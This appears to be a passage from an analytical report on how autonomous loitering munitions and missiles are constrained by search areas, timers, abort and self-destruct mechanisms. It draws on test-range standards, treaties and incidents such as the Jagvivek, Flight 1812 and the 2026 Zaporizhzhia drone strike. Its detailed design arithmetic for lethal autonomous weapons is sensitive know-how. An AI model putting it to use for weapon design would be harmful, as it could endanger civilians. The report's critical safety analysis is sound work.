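The munition should end its flight when the timer expires. If the classifier's confidence drops during an attack, the munition only needs to abandon that attack, because the object may be a tractor and there is still time to search for a tank. But if the munition circles back and approaches the tractor from another angle, the classifier could mislabel it again. The software could therefore record the rejected object's location and block attacks there for the rest of the flight, although this would spare some real tanks.

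The time limit also needs a rule about attacks in progress. If the window closes after ten minutes and a dive takes 8.5 seconds, the munition must not start a dive after 9 minutes 51.5 seconds. Otherwise it will either attack late or have to abort the dive close to the ground.

Most of these triggers do not depend on the classifier, but a confident mistake may set off none of them. The chance of stopping a wrong attack is

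P(stopped) = P(a trigger occurs in time) × P(the abort works, given a trigger)

If an abort trigger occurs in time in 30 percent of wrong attacks, an abort mechanism that works 99 percent of the time stops 29.7 percent of them. Raising its reliability to 99.9 percent increases that to only 29.97 percent. But when the time window expires, the clock almost always supplies the trigger, so stopping the weapon depends almost entirely on the mechanism.

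### How far the munition travels after the trigger

No abort takes effect at once. The US Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers the equipment that ends the flight of errant missiles and drones over test ranges. It says most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination. The vehicle keeps flying during any delay, so planners also have to count those from tracking, displays, radio transmission and the safety officer's reaction.

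Suppose a loitering munition dives at 50 metres per second, at an angle of 45 degrees, from a height of 300 metres. Its path to the target is 424 metres long. To abort, it pulls out of the dive along an arc of radius

r = v² / a

where v is its speed and a is its acceleration across the flight path. With a at 20 metres per second squared, about twice gravity, r is 125 metres. The munition loses r(1 − cos 45°), or about 37 metres of height, before it flies level. It also loses height during the delay before the pull-out begins.

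| Source of the abort | Delay | Distance travelled during the delay | Height needed to abort | Latest trigger before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard monitor | 0.25 s | 12.5 m | 45 m | 1.3 s |
| Operator | 2.25 s | 112.5 m | 116 m | 3.3 s |

The operator's delay of 2.25 seconds includes two seconds for the video to arrive, the operator to react and the order to travel back. Both heights are minimums, since they leave no clearance above the ground. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover 675 metres during the operator's delay, before it started to turn.

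The last seconds are also when the camera has its best view. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so at the monitor's last chance to stop the attack, 64 metres from impact, the object looks 6.6 times as wide as it did at the start of the dive. An image clear enough to show the classifier or the operator that the object is a tractor may therefore arrive too late to use. Designers can shorten the period in which the attack can't be stopped by using a slower dive or a sharper pull-out, or they can make the munition inspect the object on a low pass before diving. However, a slower attack or an extra pass gives the enemy more time to move or shoot.

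The munition doesn't need to manoeuvre to disarm its warhead. If disarming takes a quarter of a second, a munition travelling at 50 metres per second can start as late as 12.5 metres from the object. But if it weighs 10 kilograms, it still hits with 12,500 joules of energy, several times that of a rifle bullet. The impact would hardly damage a tank, but it could kill a person.

### Choosing a safe state

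Every safe state leaves some danger:

| Safe state | What it needs | Harm it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Enough power, working controls, a correct position and a way to land | Brings explosives back over friendly troops |
| Ditch | A correct position and an empty place within reach | The falling munition can hit someone, and its warhead stays on the ground |
| Disarm | A mechanism that reliably interrupts the firing circuit | The munition still comes down, and its explosive remains |
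| Self-destruct | A working fuze and nobody nearby | Blast and fragments, or a live warhead on the ground if the mechanism fails |

The best way to abort depends on why the munition is aborting. After a lost link, its navigation and controls may still work well enough for it to return. If its position estimate is wrong, it may fly to a village instead of its return point, or self-destruct over one. Disarming does not depend on position, so it makes sense as the first step of any abort that does not end in self-destruction.

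Test ranges have stricter rules for ending a flight. The Range Commanders Council standard requires termination to be irrevocable and the aircraft to lose its ability to glide. It notes that forcing an aircraft out of controlled flight with its own control surfaces may be preferable to using explosives. A munition can therefore abandon an attack by pulling out of its dive, but it still needs a separate way to end its flight if the controls fail.

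The munition can also fly to a preset place and crash there. This happened during Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme for bombs that exchange information and divide targets among themselves. In December 2020 an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. McRell (2021), in *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, dates the test to 13 December, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* dates it to 15 December.

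According to the laboratory, the bombs established radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software applied rules that a mission planner had loaded, ranked the jammer below other targets and selected the two with the highest priority. But the bombs carried an improper software load, and the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system inside each bomb. Both bombs hit a "fail-safe target location" instead.

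The laboratory does not explain how the fail-safe worked. The result fits a design in which a bomb flies to the preset location unless it receives a valid command to go elsewhere. This default is robust because the bomb goes to the same location whatever blocks the command, so nothing has to detect the fault. It does not protect against a command that gives the wrong target. The preset location must also be empty, which is easier to ensure on a test range than behind enemy lines.

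Two bombs with the same software fault are weak evidence of how often the fallback would work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that the programme's last test, in May 2021, used six bombs and met its three objectives. However, hitting the chosen targets is not evidence about the fallback either.

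### When the radio link fails

A munition that loses contact with its operator can either stop, which wastes the mission, or continue without a human check. Suppose an unsupervised classifier would cause 10 wrong attacks in 1,000 sorties, and an operator with a working link would prevent 8 of them. Suppose also that the enemy jams the link on some sorties before any attack begins.

| Sorties that lose the link | Wrong attacks if munitions continue | Wrong attacks if munitions stop | Missions lost by stopping |
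|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 500 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 0.2 | 900 |

If the munitions continue when jammed, the enemy's jamming determines how often a human checks the target. An army that relies on the operator to catch mistakes would have the least protection against them where jamming is heaviest. If the munitions stop when jammed, the enemy can defeat most of them without shooting any down.

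Some armies avoid this dilemma by giving up the link in advance. The ten drones in the reported Ukrainian test of 2024 cut their own radio links before searching. Such a weapon normally searches without a link, so a lost link cannot trigger an abort, and nobody can order the weapon to stop.

As a compromise, a munition that loses contact might continue only against an object the operator has already approved, or keep searching without attacking while it tries to reconnect. It also needs a rule about how long an interruption may last. On test ranges, a timer starts when the receiver stops detecting the command signal, and its length depends on the vehicle's performance. A short timer causes needless aborts, but a five-second timer would let a munition travelling at 40 metres per second fly 200 metres unsupervised.

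US policy partly addresses the problem. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a link cannot get that input, so it must terminate. But this rule applies only when the weapon cannot stay within its time, area or other constraints. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure but sets no separate default for a lost link. An autonomous munition that loses contact inside its permitted area with five minutes left could therefore continue without breaking this rule.

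### Flight termination on test ranges

Test ranges have the most developed rules for stopping a flying machine. They require a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 terminations without a failure, by the rule of three.

The Range Commanders Council normally accepts that a system meets the requirement if it complies with the standard's design rules, its components pass extensive tests and the complete system passes checks before flight, so nobody has to destroy 3,000 missiles to show it. This approach works because the system is simple enough for engineers to analyse how its parts fail, which they cannot do for the classifier.

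The design rules deal mainly with common-cause failures. The termination system must have its own power, keep working if any other system on the vehicle fails, and have no single fault that can disable it. Where practical, engineers mount duplicate components far apart and facing different ways, so that damage to one does not destroy the other. A system that terminates flights automatically needs at least two independent sources of position, and its tracking data may not drop out for more than three seconds. Operators must also be able to verify its software and configuration remotely, which is meant to catch the kind of mistake that spoiled the first Golden Horde test.

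Engineers can test much of this without losing the vehicle. When Geuther and colleagues developed the device that cut power to NASA's drones, they first used its signal to switch on a light. They then had it cut an unconnected wire before attaching the cutter to the motors' power cable. They also flew search patterns to check that Safeguard would not end a normal flight. A munitions maker could follow the same steps with an inert warhead.

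Making false aborts less likely can make missed aborts more likely. Two receivers can share their signals so that a loss of power or signal ends the flight only if both detect it. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of a false abort falls to 0.01 percent. But if each also has a 1 percent chance of missing a real failure, the chance of a missed abort rises to about 2 percent, because a miss by either receiver prevents the abort. If either receiver can end the flight alone, the chance of a false abort is about 2 percent and the chance of a missed one is 0.01 percent. The range standard allows fail-safe systems that may end a flight needlessly if the team running the test estimates how often this will happen, shows that people remain safe and accepts the lost missions.

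On a test range, safety staff control the termination system, and the team that wants the test to succeed needs their approval to activate it. In war, the commander who wants the target destroyed may also decide how readily the munition aborts.

A small munition may also lack room for everything the standard requires. For small vehicles, ranges can approve, case by case, systems without physically separate duplicates. Civil space regulators also distinguish between "highly reliable" and "reduced reliability" flight safety systems, as described in a Federal Register notice (2025). An army that cites range practice to support its abort mechanism would therefore need to show which version it had built and that it still worked under jamming.

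### What treaties require of weapons that end themselves

Three treaties require certain weapons to become harmless without anyone's help. The oldest, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, deals with mines and torpedoes at sea. Its first article, in the text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
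- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark.

These abort rules cover a lost link, a breach of the permitted area and a failed attack, but they give no acceptable failure rate. The convention has also had little direct force. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, it has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law.

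*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an agreement on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

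If exactly 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the backup may therefore fail in at most 1 percent of those mines:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Up to 1,000 of every 10,000 scattered anti-personnel mines could still be live after a month, and up to 10 after four months. These limits govern how the mines are designed and built, not how many live ones clearance teams later find. They do not apply to scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible".

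The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is more relevant to weapons with target classifiers. It bans cluster munitions, but *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), on the British government's legislation website, sets out which weapons fall outside the definition. An exempt weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each must weigh more than 4 kilograms, detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The exemption sets no maximum failure rate for either of these safeguards.

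Field experience is a reason to want such a figure. *M85* (2007), by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, examined Israeli submunitions that remained in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. The M85 had a self-destruct mechanism, and earlier tests had suggested that only one or two percent would fail to explode. King and his colleagues estimated that about 10 percent had failed in combat. That is close to the protocol's limit for self-destruction alone, and about 100 times its limit for mines with a working backup, which the M85 lacked. The comparison is loose, because the protocol does not cover submunitions and the M85's mechanism was not electronic. Still, the M85 shows that failure rates measured on a test range can be several times too low for a mechanism that has to work after firing, flight and a hard landing.

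A self-destruct mechanism helps least when the fault that stopped the main fuze also stops the mechanism. A battery that runs down avoids much of this problem because it needs no signal to start draining. It drains too slowly to stop an attack. But if a munition aborts correctly, lands in a field and fails to destroy itself, a dead battery makes it less likely to kill a farmer who finds it months later.

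## Where have these limits held in practice, and where have they failed?

Armed forces relied on search areas, timers and self-destruct mechanisms long before anyone trained a neural network to choose targets. The seekers on those older weapons used rules written by engineers, so their history can't be used to estimate how often a learned classifier errs. But the limits on those weapons were much the same, and the containment argument assumes that a weapon will stay within its limits and that this will keep the harm tolerable. The record of the older weapons bears on both assumptions.

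### Three missiles that searched for their own targets

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005 with something like all four limits. Its radar searches for reflections typical of armoured vehicles. Before launch, the crew could set the search area so that the missile would fly over friendly troops without attacking them. If it found nothing there, it was supposed to destroy itself, and its fuel limited how long it could search.

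The design suited a war in which columns of enemy tanks advanced across open country with nothing else nearby. In Afghanistan the targets were often small groups of fighters or single pickups that could be mistaken for a farmer's, sometimes close to houses. The rules of engagement also required the crew to identify the target themselves. In 2008 the RAF therefore introduced a second version that can also follow a laser spot, which a person holds on the chosen vehicle until the missile hits.

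Crews mostly preferred this version, with good reason, because the look-alikes were often right beside the targets and a smaller search area would not have helped much. The original mode still had uses. In Libya in 2011, Tornado crews reportedly fired more than 20 of the older missiles at a column of armoured vehicles in the desert, a situation close to the one the designers had in mind. No wrong attack by a searching Brimstone is publicly known, but the RAF used that mode so rarely that this is weak evidence that the limits work. Harm was prevented mainly by the decision not to rely on the limits where the ground was crowded.

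The US Air Force wanted to go further with LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small winged munition that would search for missile launchers, air defences and other vehicles. The design goals listed by the Federation of American Scientists included a launch range of more than 100 kilometres, a search area of 50 square kilometres per munition, and 16 munitions per fighter. They also included a "low false target attack rate", with no figure given.

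The missing figure matters a great deal at this scale. In Dunkel's simulations, described earlier, a rate of 0.005 wrong attacks per square kilometre was already low enough that having a second munition confirm the target was counterproductive. Over 50 square kilometres, that rate gives an average of 0.25 wrong attacks, or a 22 percent chance that a munition attacks a look-alike if it does not find a real target first. On the same assumption, a fighter's full load of 16 munitions would make about 3.5 wrong attacks.

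Even with only 0.05 look-alikes per square kilometre, each munition would meet 2.5 on average. Showing that its risk of a wrong attack was no more than one in 1,000 would take the 7,500 error-free trials calculated earlier. At a risk of one in 1,000, the planned stock of 12,000 munitions would make about 12 wrong attacks if an air force used them all in areas without targets. The United States cancelled LOCAAS in the 2000s without putting it into service, so nobody knows how well its limits would have worked in combat.

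The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile entered service in the 1980s. It flew to the area where its target was expected to be, then switched on a radar seeker to find it. The US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s, partly because ships moved during its flight. At about 500 knots, the missile took half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In that time, a 30-knot warship could move anywhere within the 707 square nautical miles calculated earlier.

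The missile could still stay within every limit loaded into it, but those limits were based on where the enemy had been at launch. Firing from closer would have reduced the error but given up the long range the missile was built for. A radio link that sends new target positions during flight is a better remedy, provided that someone is still tracking the target and the link works despite jamming.

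### A freighter in a closed area

The Navy kept a shorter-range missile, the Harpoon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), it had a nominal range of 65 miles and flew at 684 miles per hour. Its longest flight therefore took under six minutes, and a 30-knot ship could move less than 3 nautical miles in that time. The ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 26 square nautical miles, compared with 707 for the Tomahawk. If movement during the flight were the only danger, the Harpoon would be far safer than the Tomahawk.

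On 12 December 1988 an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier USS Constellation fired a practice Harpoon missile at an old hull in the Pacific Missile Range, northwest of the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile instead hit the superstructure of an Indian freighter, the Jagvivek, near the radio room and killed a crewman.

Several precautions should have prevented this. The Navy had announced the exercise four days earlier, closed the area, several thousand square miles of ocean, and broadcast radio warnings to ships. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy routinely surveyed the area thoroughly for ships and aircraft before firing, and that he would find it hard to believe nobody had done so that day. The missile carried no explosive.

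The Navy said that the freighter was in restricted waters. In the same statement, quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988), it conceded that the missile was "fired close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" for the seeker to guide on it. But the ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said that the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was out of the danger area. Navy officials could not confirm this and promised to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

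The dispute affects who was to blame. If the captain was right, the people who controlled the area steered a ship into danger and then declared the area safe. Otherwise, the ship entered despite the warnings. Either way, the Navy fired into an area it wrongly believed was clear. At an assumed 15 knots, a freighter covers 10 nautical miles in 40 minutes, so even a correct report of its position would have been badly out of date by launch.

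The size of the closed area did not help either. A square of 3,000 square miles is about 55 miles wide, and a 15-knot ship takes more than three hours to cross it. Somebody has to find every ship in that space and track it until the firing is over. Unlike a geofence, a closure relies on uninvolved ships to stay out and does not make the missile reject one that enters.

The missile may have worked as its designers intended, since it stayed inside the closed area and attacked a ship. A perfect ship classifier would not have prevented the attack, but a much smaller search area around the old hull might have, since the Navy was in a good position to know where its own target was. Press reports do not establish how wide an area the crew had set the seeker to search.

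The missile had no warhead, which limited the damage but did not prevent a death. It weighed 1,000 pounds, according to Deseret News. At 684 miles per hour, a missile of that weight has about 21 million joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as 5 kilograms of TNT releases, though this one would have been somewhat lighter after burning fuel. Removing the warhead from a fast missile is therefore a poor substitute for making the missile miss.

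### An airliner over the Black Sea

Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk on 4 October 2001 when it broke up over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. At the time, Ukrainian forces were firing missiles at target drones during an air-defence exercise in Crimea.

Ukraine at first denied that it could have been responsible, but US officials said early on that a missile appeared to have hit the aircraft. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that the warhead of an S-200, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, had destroyed it. Ukraine's defence minister lost his post, and the government later paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Ukrainian courts rejected the airline's lawsuit and accepted expert evidence that cast doubt on the missile explanation.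 The two countries still dispute who was responsible, although most accounts outside Ukraine follow the committee.

If the committee is right, the accident is easiest to explain by how an S-200 finds its target. A ground radar points a beam at the target, and the missile flies towards the reflection. The beam also continues past the target. In the usual reconstruction, another missile destroyed the drone first, and the S-200 flew on towards the next strong reflection in the same direction, which came from an airliner some 250 kilometres from the launch site.

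The exercise had an area limit, because the military had closed a zone to air traffic, and a target limit, because the crews meant to fire only at drones. But the seeker required only that an object reflect the beam, and an airliner does that better than a small drone. The last protection would have been a self-destruct mechanism that triggered as soon as the missile lost its target. If the missile still had a reflection to follow, however, it may never have registered a loss, and then even a perfectly reliable mechanism would not have triggered.

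A closed zone around the drones protects other aircraft only if something stops the missiles from leaving it. The buffer calculated earlier for a loitering munition was 500 metres because a monitor could make the munition fall. For a missile with no such monitor, the buffer is its entire range. The planners would have had to clear the sky for well over 200 kilometres in the direction of fire, or use a shorter-range missile.

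### The ship that placed the target

On 10 May 2020, a missile struck the Konarak, an Iranian naval vessel, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman that also involved a larger Iranian warship, the Jamaran. The Konarak had taken a target out to sea for the exercise and was still near it. The Iranian navy reported 19 dead and 15 injured. Iranian state television said the Konarak had not moved far enough away from the target.

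Unlike the Jagvivek, the Konarak belonged in the area, so anyone who surveyed the water before firing might well have reported it clear of outsiders. A class limit of "ships" also allowed the attack, just as it would have allowed the attack on the freighter. It is not clear whether the missile's seeker locked onto the Konarak instead of the target or somebody had aimed the missile at the wrong vessel.

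The simplest safeguard would have been a time limit that began with an event instead of at a fixed time. At 15 knots, a ship needs 20 minutes to get 5 nautical miles away from a target. If the firing window opens at a fixed time and the ship is ten minutes late, it will be only 2.5 nautical miles away. If the window opens only when the ship reports that it has reached a safe distance, the same delay postpones the firing by ten minutes and endangers nobody. The attacker's own side also added an object to the area in 1991, when the Missouri released chaff and a friendly Phalanx gun fired at it.

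### Ten drones near Bakhmut

If it happened as described, the reported Ukrainian test of 2024 is the first known use of a learned classifier to kill soldiers with no human check. Most of what is public about it comes from one man, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke to New Scientist in June 2026. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quotes his description of the instruction: "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

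That instruction contains an area limit and hardly any other. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, the operators programmed the route in advance, and the attack mode came on only after the drones had reached the designated area. It is unknown whether anything would have switched that mode off if a drone had drifted out of the area. The battery presumably set a time limit, since a quadcopter cannot stay in the air for long.

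"Everything" sets no limit on target class. The classifier must have had some criteria for excluding objects such as trees, but it apparently did not have to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a man with a rifle from a man with his hands up. Civilians and people surrendering were protected only if they were not in the area. Small Wars Journal places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Most civilians stay away from a front line, but some may remain in a town, and no published evidence shows how the operators established who was there.

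The drones had no radio link, so nobody could call off an attack, and they sent back no video. According to Niles, someone later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. These findings don't show whether the limits held. If each drone could attack only once, three of the ten would have been enough to cause these losses. The rest could have crashed, found nothing, hit the same truck or attacked something outside the area without the piloted drones inspecting it.

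Even if there were exactly three attacks and all were correct, the true share of wrong attacks could be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It is also easier to find wreckage and bodies in an inspection from the air than to determine what someone was doing just before he died.

The sources disagree on how closely Kokhanovskyy was involved. Niles describes the drones as those of Kokhanovskyy's company, whereas PCWPlus reports that his present company took no part and that he claims first-hand knowledge of the project. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the report the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing a person on its own decision, but the report depends on the account of a manufacturer who wants the rules on such weapons changed.

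Those rules were themselves a limit, since Ukraine forbids fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. If the ban already applied in 2024, somebody set it aside for the test. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) adds that officials at the same press event spoke of discussions between the government and defence companies about relaxing the ban. The ban is procedural, so it works only if the people who launch the drone follow it, and they have the strongest reason to make an exception.

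Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took this as a sign that drones with a human in control had proved more effective. That is possible, but the ban or fear of publicity would explain the decision equally well.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports for the New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then choose the exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Before it could do so, it crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused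 by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, and explains that the drone had failed to get round a building near the petrol station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists several findings that together are evidence that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code indicating which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

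These findings come from one side in the war. Reporters saw two other drones of the same kind and photographed their computers, which Nvidia identified. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That leaves some doubt about its exact target, but it is unlikely that a person was steering it remotely, because none of the drones in the group had a radio link.

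On paper, the limits were tight. The engagement area was apparently a single petrol station, a tiny fraction of the 50 square kilometres planned for one LOCAAS. The target class was narrow, since few things look like a propane tank. The drone navigated by comparing landmarks with its stored pictures, so false satellite signals like those Ukraine blamed for the strike in Latvia would not have diverted it.

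None of this controlled where the drone might crash on the way. The area limit restricted where it could look for a target, but its route ran through a city. The petrol station was also too small to contain an explosion. If it was 50 metres wide, a warhead that is dangerous within 25 metres would endanger people outside wherever in the station it exploded, even with perfect navigation.

As far as anyone has established, the drone also had no useful way to abort. With no link, nobody could order it to stop. To abort on its own, it would have needed a rule to break off when an obstacle blocked its path, and a safe place to come down, which a small winged drone flying low over a city rarely has. Ukrainian officials say that some of the other drones did not explode on impact and remained intact. That left explosives and a readable copy of the software on the ground in a city. If those drones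 had a self-destruct mechanism, it failed.

The target classifier may have made no mistake. The known cause of the three deaths is a collision with a building, and certifying the classifier would not have prevented it unless the evidence also covered the software that steered the drone. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer, says the system learned to track its objects in virtual reality. Nobody has published an error rate, and simulated images may well be a poor guide to a real city.

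### When the limits surround civilians

If the drone had cleared the building, it would have reached the right place, found an object of the permitted class and blown up a propane tank at a petrol station. The explosion might have killed more people than the crash did, even though every limit would have worked.

The calculations for area and time do not include this kind of harm. An attack is wrong in these calculations only if the weapon hits a look-alike, and a propane tank is not a look-alike if propane tanks are the target class. With a perfect classifier, the calculated probability of a wrong attack at the petrol station is therefore zero, even though people are standing next to the tank.

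When the limits are drawn around a civilian place, tightening them puts the people there in more danger. At a petrol station whose position is known, a smaller search area makes the drone more likely to hit the fuel tank and blow it up. A good geofence keeps the drone near the customers, and a narrow target class keeps it from hitting an empty shed instead. The limits protect only people elsewhere, and only if the drone reaches the station without an accident.

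Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed at pumps and tanks at petrol stations in its tests, as well as at military recruitment centres, though they did not know why. If they are right, the operators drew the limit around the place they wanted to hit, so carelessness in drawing it does not explain the deaths.

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons, writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and uses the case to show how hard it becomes to connect a death with anyone's intention. The quotation fairly describes the last seconds of the flight, but it leaves out the operators' more important choice, which was to select the petrol station. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect people to be there.

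Kramer also reports an argument in favour of such weapons, that unlike an unguided bomb they can examine what they are about to hit. The argument holds for a weapon that checks for reasons to hold fire. From what investigators found, this drone searched for propane tanks, and nothing suggests that it would have turned away if it had detected a person.

### How the limits failed

The failures are of several different kinds, and a remedy for one often does nothing about another.

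| Failure | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | Flight 1812, if the investigators are right; the Ukrainian drones that hit the fuel depot in Latvia | The weapon went beyond the area that people had cleared or chosen |
| Boundary badly drawn | The Zaporizhzhia strike | The area was a civilian place, reached by a route through a city |
| Area not empty | The Jagvivek; the Konarak | A ship that nobody meant to hit was close to the target |
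| Object mistaken for the class | The Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery; the chaff that drew fire from a Phalanx, in one of two accounts | The object met criteria that were meant for a missile |
| Abort not carried out | The M85 submunitions in Lebanon; possibly Flight 1812 | The weapon or submunition did not destroy itself when it should have |
| Limits loosened by users | The test near Bakhmut, if the ban already applied | The operators allowed attacks on everything in the area, with no human check |

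A better geofence would address only the case in the first row, while a better classifier would mainly help with the fourth. A missile would have needed to tell individual vessels apart, or search a smaller area of water, to avoid hitting either ship in the third row.

The table has no row for limits that held, because there is little evidence of them. The two bombs in the first Golden Horde test flew to their preset location after a software fault, which counts as a success for the fallback. Brimstone and the anti-ship Tomahawk avoided mishaps at least partly because their users declined to rely on the limits in difficult conditions, so we can learn little from them about how well the mechanisms work.

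Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they are not a representative sample. The Jagvivek made the news because a civilian died. The Bakhmut test became public two years later because a manufacturer talked about it, and details of the Zaporizhzhia strike are known only because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Reporters rarely cover uneventful launches or attacks on the wrong target that leave no witnesses, and a drone without a radio link produces no video or operator's log to check afterwards.

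Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in waves in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from the Crimean tests. The number of drones each side has launched is not public.

Even a known total of firings would leave the accident rate very uncertain. If the US Navy had fired 1,000 practice Harpoons under the same conditions and hit one freighter, the 90 percent confidence interval for the accident rate would run from about 0.05 to 4.7 per 1,000 firings. The top of that range is more than 90 times the bottom. The software in the learned classifiers may also change from month to month, so launches of an old version are weak evidence about the current one.

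Single cases are more useful for disproving claims that something cannot happen. The Jagvivek case shows that a closed area is not always empty. The Zaporizhzhia strike shows that a weapon limited to a small area and a narrow target class can still endanger civilians. To learn how often limits work, an army would have to record every launch, including those in which the weapon found nothing, and inspect the ground afterwards even where it expected no damage.

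## How much certification do safety standards and military policy let such limits replace?

Because the failure rate of containment limits is unknown, the case for relying on them has to rest on the weapon's design and the conditions of its use. Engineers routinely make similar cases for civil drones, cars and military software, all of which include components that nobody has fully proved. The rules for each may require less evidence about such a component if something else limits the harm it can do, but they also set requirements for that limit.

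### Civil drones

An operator who wants to fly a drone without certifying it like an airliner can use a method called SORA. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, separates the area where the drone is supposed to fly from its surroundings.

The method rates the planned flight from I to VI, based on the people below the drone and the aircraft around it. A higher rating, called a SAIL, requires more evidence that the drone will stay under control. A buffer surrounds the flight area, and the adjacent area lies beyond the buffer. The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, but at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. The more people live there, the stronger the containment must be.

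For the loitering munition in the earlier examples, which flies at 40 metres per second, the adjacent area would extend 7.2 kilometres. Its speed would put it in the class for drones of up to 8 metres and 75 metres per second. The containment levels for that class are:

| SAIL | Under 50 people per km² nearby | Under 500 | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 | No upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Out of scope | Out of scope |
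| III | Low | Low | Medium | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Out of scope |
| V | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| VI | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Containment and evidence about the drone can partly replace each other. Next to a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, a flight at level II needs high containment, while one at level IV needs only low containment. If the surroundings are more crowded than that, even the method's strongest containment is not enough for a flight at level III or below.

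But containment protects only people outside the flight area. Risk to people inside it raises the SAIL, and if that risk is too high, the operator has to seek full certification however good the containment is.

The CAA's *Containment requirements*, the UK version of these rules, define the three levels. The operator can meet the first requirement either with a failure rate or by showing that no single failure of a given kind makes the drone leave its flight area:

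| Level | Leaving the flight area | Going past the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 1 departure per 1,000 flight hours, or no probable single failure causes one | No separate requirement |
| Medium | Same as low | No single failure may cause it, and software that could directly cause it must meet a standard that the CAA accepts |
| High | Less than 1 departure per 10,000 flight hours, or no remote single failure causes one | Same as medium |

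A probable failure is one that engineers expect at least once in a single drone's life. A remote failure is unlikely in any one drone, but engineers expect several across all drones of that type.

If the munition flies for ten minutes, the low level allows less than one departure in 6,000 sorties and the high level less than one in 60,000. In the earlier example with an autopilot and an independent monitor, one flight in 100,000 escaped, which would meet the high level. When false satellite positions misled both, one in 1,000 escaped, six times the low level's limit.

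By the rule of three, demonstrating the high level by flying would take about 30,000 hours without a departure, so the CAA also accepts a written appraisal of the design. For the medium and high levels, an independent flight termination system, like NASA's Safeguard, is one way to keep the drone from going past the buffer. The evidence then has to cover the termination system and its independence from the autopilot, so the autopilot itself can remain unproven.

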